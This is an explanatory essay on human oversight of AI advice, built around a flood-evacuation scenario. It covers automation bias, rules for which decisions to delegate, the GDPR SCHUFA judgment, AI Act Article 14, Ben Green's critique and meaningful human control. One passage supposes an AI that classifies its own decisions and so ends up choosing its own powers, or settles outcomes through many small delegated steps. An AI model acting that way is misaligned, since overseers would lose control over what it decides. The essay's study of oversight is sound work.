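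An institution can give reviewers more time by asking for forecasts earlier, employing enough of them and settling the hardest questions before the river rises. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's estimates about half the weight in their final answers, and the AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure. A deadline didn't make Shaw and Nave's participants defer to the AI more, but it made their own thinking worse, which is reason enough to give reviewers more time.

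The institution also needs staff who can disagree. The engineer needs the same independent gauge readings and practice that a fallback would require, and a boss whose career doesn't depend on the decision to buy the system. If asking a colleague feels like an imposition, as it did to some people in the diary study, the city can make someone responsible for answering questions.

People who override the system need protection too. Suppose a duty officer will lose a promotion if she wrongly overrides it, but everyone will blame the software if she wrongly follows it. If the first outcome is ten times as bad for her as the second, she protects her career by following the system unless she is more than about 91 per cent sure it is wrong. The city can remove this incentive by judging both choices on what she knew and recorded at the time, not on the outcome. That wouldn't excuse an officer who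 ignored the evidence, whichever choice she made.

### When friction wastes good advice

One objection to these practices is that AI advice is usually good, and people who are made to hesitate will reject some of the good advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Changing how people saw the advice changed how often they followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

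In Buçinca and colleagues' study, forcing raised people's accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about five when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI were wrong one time in 20, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly four points. The five-point loss is uncertain, though, and people might respond differently to a more accurate AI.

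The objection is therefore right about routine questions where the system has a good record and people have no extra information, and about cases where a delay would do more harm than the mistakes it might prevent. For example, making the mayor wait 30 seconds before every river forecast would annoy her without improving her decisions.

The case against compulsory pauses is much weaker when the pause gives people new information. A call to the bridge can reveal something that thinking about the plan would not. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Qazi and colleagues gave doctors coloured reliability ratings that also showed them where to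 look harder, and those doctors did better. Institutions should therefore focus on making checks easier and use compulsory pauses sparingly.

The objection also doesn't apply to choices about values. If the mayor pauses and decides to move the care homes first, fewer people may leave in the first few hours, but she may have meant to give the care homes priority.

### Which decisions to hand over

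A city can't apply all of these practices to every decision, so it needs a rule for what it may delegate. It could ask four questions in order:

1. **Do the people affected reasonably disagree about what matters most?** If so, someone who answers to them must set the priorities. The AI can work out what each set of priorities would mean, and the remaining questions apply to carrying them out.
2. **Could a mistake do serious harm?** If not, the AI may decide, and staff should check a sample of its decisions.
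3. **Would somebody notice a mistake in time to undo it?** If so, the AI may decide while that person watches the results.
4. **Can the city check the results often enough to know how reliable the AI is?** If so, the AI may act within limits that people have set when waiting for approval would do more harm than its known mistakes. In all other cases, a person decides and the AI only advises.

| Decision | What settles the question | Who decides |
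|---|---|---|
| Which shelter gets the spare blankets | A mistake does little harm | The AI, with sample checks |
| Which streets the empty buses go to next | A dispatcher can see a mistake and redirect a bus | The AI, with a dispatcher watching |
| When to shut an underpass as water rises | The city can test this often, and approval would take too long | The AI, within set limits |
| Whether to evacuate the district | A mistake could kill people, and floods are too rare to build up a record | The mayor |
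| Whether the care homes go first | People disagree about whose safety comes first | The city council, before any flood |

Nobody has tested this rule, and it has obvious weak points. People have to answer the questions themselves, because a system that classified its own decisions could end up choosing its own powers. Many small, reversible decisions can also add up to one that nobody can undo. If the AI sends one bus after another away from the care homes, it has settled the order of evacuation without any person deciding it. The city should therefore review related decisions together, and each delegation should expire unless someone renews it.

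### Three days and twenty minutes

The mayor's team has three days and needs no more than one to write down its views, question the system and hear from the critic. The engineer inspects the bridge and finds that it will probably have to close on the second night. The head of social care finds that one care home has only a ground floor, while the others have safe upper floors with generators. The mayor evacuates the single-storey home while it is still light, keeps the residents of the others upstairs and starts the buses a day early. She uses most of the AI's timetable, but the plan now depends on her priorities and on what her staff found.

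With twenty minutes, she can use only a short version of these practices, and only if the city has rehearsed it.

| Minutes | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The mayor and the duty engineer look at the gauges and each write down what they would do |
| 2–4 | They read the recommendation and the runner-up, and identify the assumption that matters most |
| 4–9 | The engineer phones the crew at the bridge, while a colleague looks for one way the plan could fail badly |
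| 9–11 | The mayor chooses and records a one-sentence reason |
| 11–20 | Staff send out the order |

The mayor has no time to debate whether the care homes should go first, so she follows the order the council chose in the spring. She doesn't recalculate the flood forecast, because the system is better at that and has a record she can trust. She spends the five minutes on the bridge, which the system lists as open because nobody has updated the entry since morning. The crew says water is already running over the road. She switches to the runner-up plan, which sends people who can walk to a school on the hill and moves everyone else to upper floors.

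If nobody answers the phone by minute nine, she has to choose without knowing whether the bridge is open. The city can decide in advance to treat an unconfirmed bridge as closed. People may then spend an unnecessary night in a school or upstairs, but the rule will keep full buses off a flooded bridge.

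## Can law ensure that a human really decides?

A city that wants its mayor to make the decisions can adopt good practices voluntarily, but a law also has to work on institutions that would rather save time. Officials who enforce the law usually review a decision after it has been made, when they may find little evidence of human involvement beyond a signature. The European Union has tried restricting fully automated decisions, and has also passed rules on what human overseers must be able to do.

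### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution could try to get around this by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends.

The main case on this began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

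After a data protection regulator rejected OQ's complaint, she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

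The CJEU was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain how it had calculated OQ's score. OQ would have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score had been calculated.

The judgment comes close to a test of effective control, because the court considered what the loan depended on, not just the bank's formal authority. By the same reasoning, a minister who signs whatever her flood system recommends isn't really deciding. But Article 22 probably wouldn't help the farmers, because it covers decisions based on personal data, and flood planning mostly involves comparing dykes and land.

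The test is also hard to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relies on the Wiesbaden court's finding about how banks behave, so the same score might not count as a decision if lenders often ignored it. As with ministers, frequent agreement is weak evidence that lenders depend on the score, so a court would learn more from what lenders did when the score was wrong.

Even where Article 22 applies, it doesn't always require a human to decide. It allows fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. People must then be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for human intervention, but the law provides that intervention only after the decision and only if they ask.

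### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of AI systems while they are in use. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*). A flood-planning system might not qualify, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

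Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
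- stop it safely.

The Act plainly covers advice, because it mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. Organisations that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This is a much better account of oversight than a signature requirement, but being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled even the doctors trained to use AI. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A developer might comply by providing a clear manual, a warning about overreliance and a stop button, without anyone testing whether the overseers notice mistakes.

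Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the postponement came into force on 27 July. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says the EU wanted the necessary standards and support in place first. Someone whose loan application fails in December 2026 can rely on Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment, but not on Article 14.

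### Green's criticism

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these assume abilities people don't have. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings, and found three main approaches.

| What the policy emphasises | Documents | Green's main objection |
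|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | A token human is enough to avoid the limits |
| Human discretion to reject the machine's advice | 14 | People often reject good advice and follow bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients don't reliably improve decisions |

Article 22 is an example of the first approach. Green put the AI Act, then still a draft, under the third.

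Much of his evidence resembles the experiments on reviewers described earlier, but he also cites cases from policing and the courts. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail.

Green's second criticism is that a promise of human oversight can make a bad system seem acceptable, and lets the people who chose it blame someone else. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, but Green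 holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had chosen to use the technology.

Oversight rules can encourage people to override correct advice. Green cites guidance from European and British regulators suggesting that decisions should count as automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. If a system were right 97 per cent of the time and staff rejected one in ten of its recommendations to show that they were thinking for themselves, most of the recommendations they rejected would be correct.

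Green is less convincing about the *Loomis* ruling that a risk score could inform a sentence but not determine it. He finds this contradictory because the score can't improve sentences unless it changes some of them. But a score could change the sentence in close cases and still leave the judge free to decide differently when the facts about a defendant call for it. The court's rule is coherent, although it is hard to tell whether a judge is following it.

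### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it for high-stakes decisions. Agencies could still rely on human oversight, but they would have to show that it works, and until then it would be assumed not to. They would test the oversight in experiments, ideally with members of the public first and then with the staff who would use the system, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

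The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use and get the city council's approval.

Green would ban some uses of algorithms, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate they were. For other uses, he would consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would let the algorithm do most of the deciding, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. His approach could therefore remove human reviewers who do more harm than good, as well as bad algorithms.

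The flood ministry could meet this burden by planting errors in the AI's advice during an exercise, then telling parliament how many of the errors its officials caught and how much correct advice they rejected. That would reveal more than Article 14's list of abilities, because it measures what the overseers do.

But the burden can harm people if it falls only on the new system. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. If an agency can keep using poor human judgement without testing it, people may suffer from its mistakes for years before a better system is approved. It would be fairer to test the existing method in the same way and compare the two.

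### What a fallible reviewer can still do

Oversight can also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. A named official can explain a decision to a court or a parliament, and a person who thinks a decision is wrong can bring the official facts the computer never had. OQ believed that some of SCHUFA's data about her was incorrect, and she could point out any errors that an employee who only reread the same data might have missed.

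Appeals also give reviewers a more useful selection of cases. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 loans and 3 per cent of the refusals are wrong. The reviewer from the earlier example corrects half of the mistakes she sees and overturns one in twenty correct decisions. Suppose also that appeals come from 30 per cent of the people the system wrongly refused and 3 per cent of the others.

| | She reviews every refusal | She reviews only appeals |
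|---|---|---|
| Refusals she reviews | 10,000 | 381 |
| Wrong refusals among them | 300 | 90 |
| Wrong refusals she corrects | 150 | 45 |
| Correct refusals she overturns | 485 | about 15 |
| Change in the number of correct decisions | −335 | about +30 |

The same reviewer makes the results worse by checking every decision but improves them by hearing appeals, even without counting any new evidence that people bring. But 255 of the 300 people wrongly refused a loan still don't get one, including 210 who never appealed. Green similarly objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that a remedy may come too late. A right of appeal is therefore worth having, but the institution should still have to show that its system works.

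People also need to know that there is something to appeal against. The AI Act gives them a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain harmful decisions, even if a person made the final decision. This right would have helped OQ.

The argument from accountability works only if the person who answers for a decision had some power over what went wrong. A minister can reasonably answer for choosing a system and setting the terms of its use. An officer who has 36 seconds for each recommendation has little control over either, so making her responsible for every mistake mainly protects her superiors.

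### What makes human control meaningful

Campaigners and diplomats who want to regulate autonomous weapons often call for *meaningful human control*, but they have struggled to define it precisely. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that it requires at least two things, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly. A program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs illustrates a failure of tracking. It gave good results, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

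*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person has to understand both. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, and the result is what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*.

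On this account, having a human in the loop isn't enough, because that person might press a button by reflex whenever a light came on. Having one may not always be necessary either. A commander could keep meaningful control of a weapon that attacks without further approval if she understood it well and used it only where it would respond to the right reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mainly discuss machines that act, but they count human operators and the software that supports their decisions as parts of one system. Their conditions can therefore also apply to a system that only advises. The flood minister's original plan fails both conditions. It doesn't track her concern for the villages, because insured value is a poor guide to what people in uninsured farmhouses would lose, just as snow is a poor guide to whether an animal is a wolf when it could also be a husky.

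The plan fails the tracing condition if the developers knew how the software measured damage but left responsibility to the minister, and she accepted it without that knowledge. This would create a responsibility gap even though the software never opened a dyke itself.

The developers could fix both faults by telling the minister how the software measures damage and letting her change the weight it gives to the villages to see whether the recommendation changes. An inspector could run the same test, and the result would be better evidence of control than a signature.

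Tracking differs from effective control by the minister, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to come from other people, such as designers or legislators. A system that followed a law on protecting homes might meet their condition while leaving the minister little choice. That could be proper, since ministers have to obey the law too. But a system that followed the priorities of its unelected supplier would also be responding to human reasons.

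People can disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad aims. A law that requires meaningful human control should therefore say whose aims the system must follow.

### Decisions that states reserve for humans

Governments have also begun to say which decisions must be made by people. However, three recent international efforts have produced no new binding rules, and they deal mainly with machines' actions rather than their advice.

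In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point.

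This political statement isn't legally binding and gives neither country a way to check what the other is doing. It is still useful because it clearly rejects letting a machine decide to launch, but it doesn't mention advice. A system could tell a president that missiles were coming, rank the possible responses and recommend one, and the president would still formally make the decision. With only minutes to respond and no other source of information, the president might have very little effective control.

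The second effort concerns autonomous weapons. At a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on them by 2028 but didn't commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

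The talks are about weapons that can identify and engage targets with some degree of autonomy. Any rules they produce would probably not cover software that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders the strike. The existing laws of war, including the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, still bind the officer and her government. But those laws don't specify how long she has to spend checking a recommendation, and an army could replace an autonomous weapon with a person who approves every target the software suggests.

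Britain has proposed something broader. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four proposed guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
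- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of this binds any country yet, and G20 agreements are normally political commitments rather than treaties. Burnham's main concern was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and the proposal doesn't mention people who rely too much on AI advice.

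The first guardrail could still apply to an adviser, but people can step in only if they notice that something is wrong. The flood minister had no sign that her plan had left out an evacuation by rail. The guardrails on disclosure and independent checks might help her more. They could require developers to tell her which options their system had discarded, and independent experts could measure how often officials catch its mistakes.
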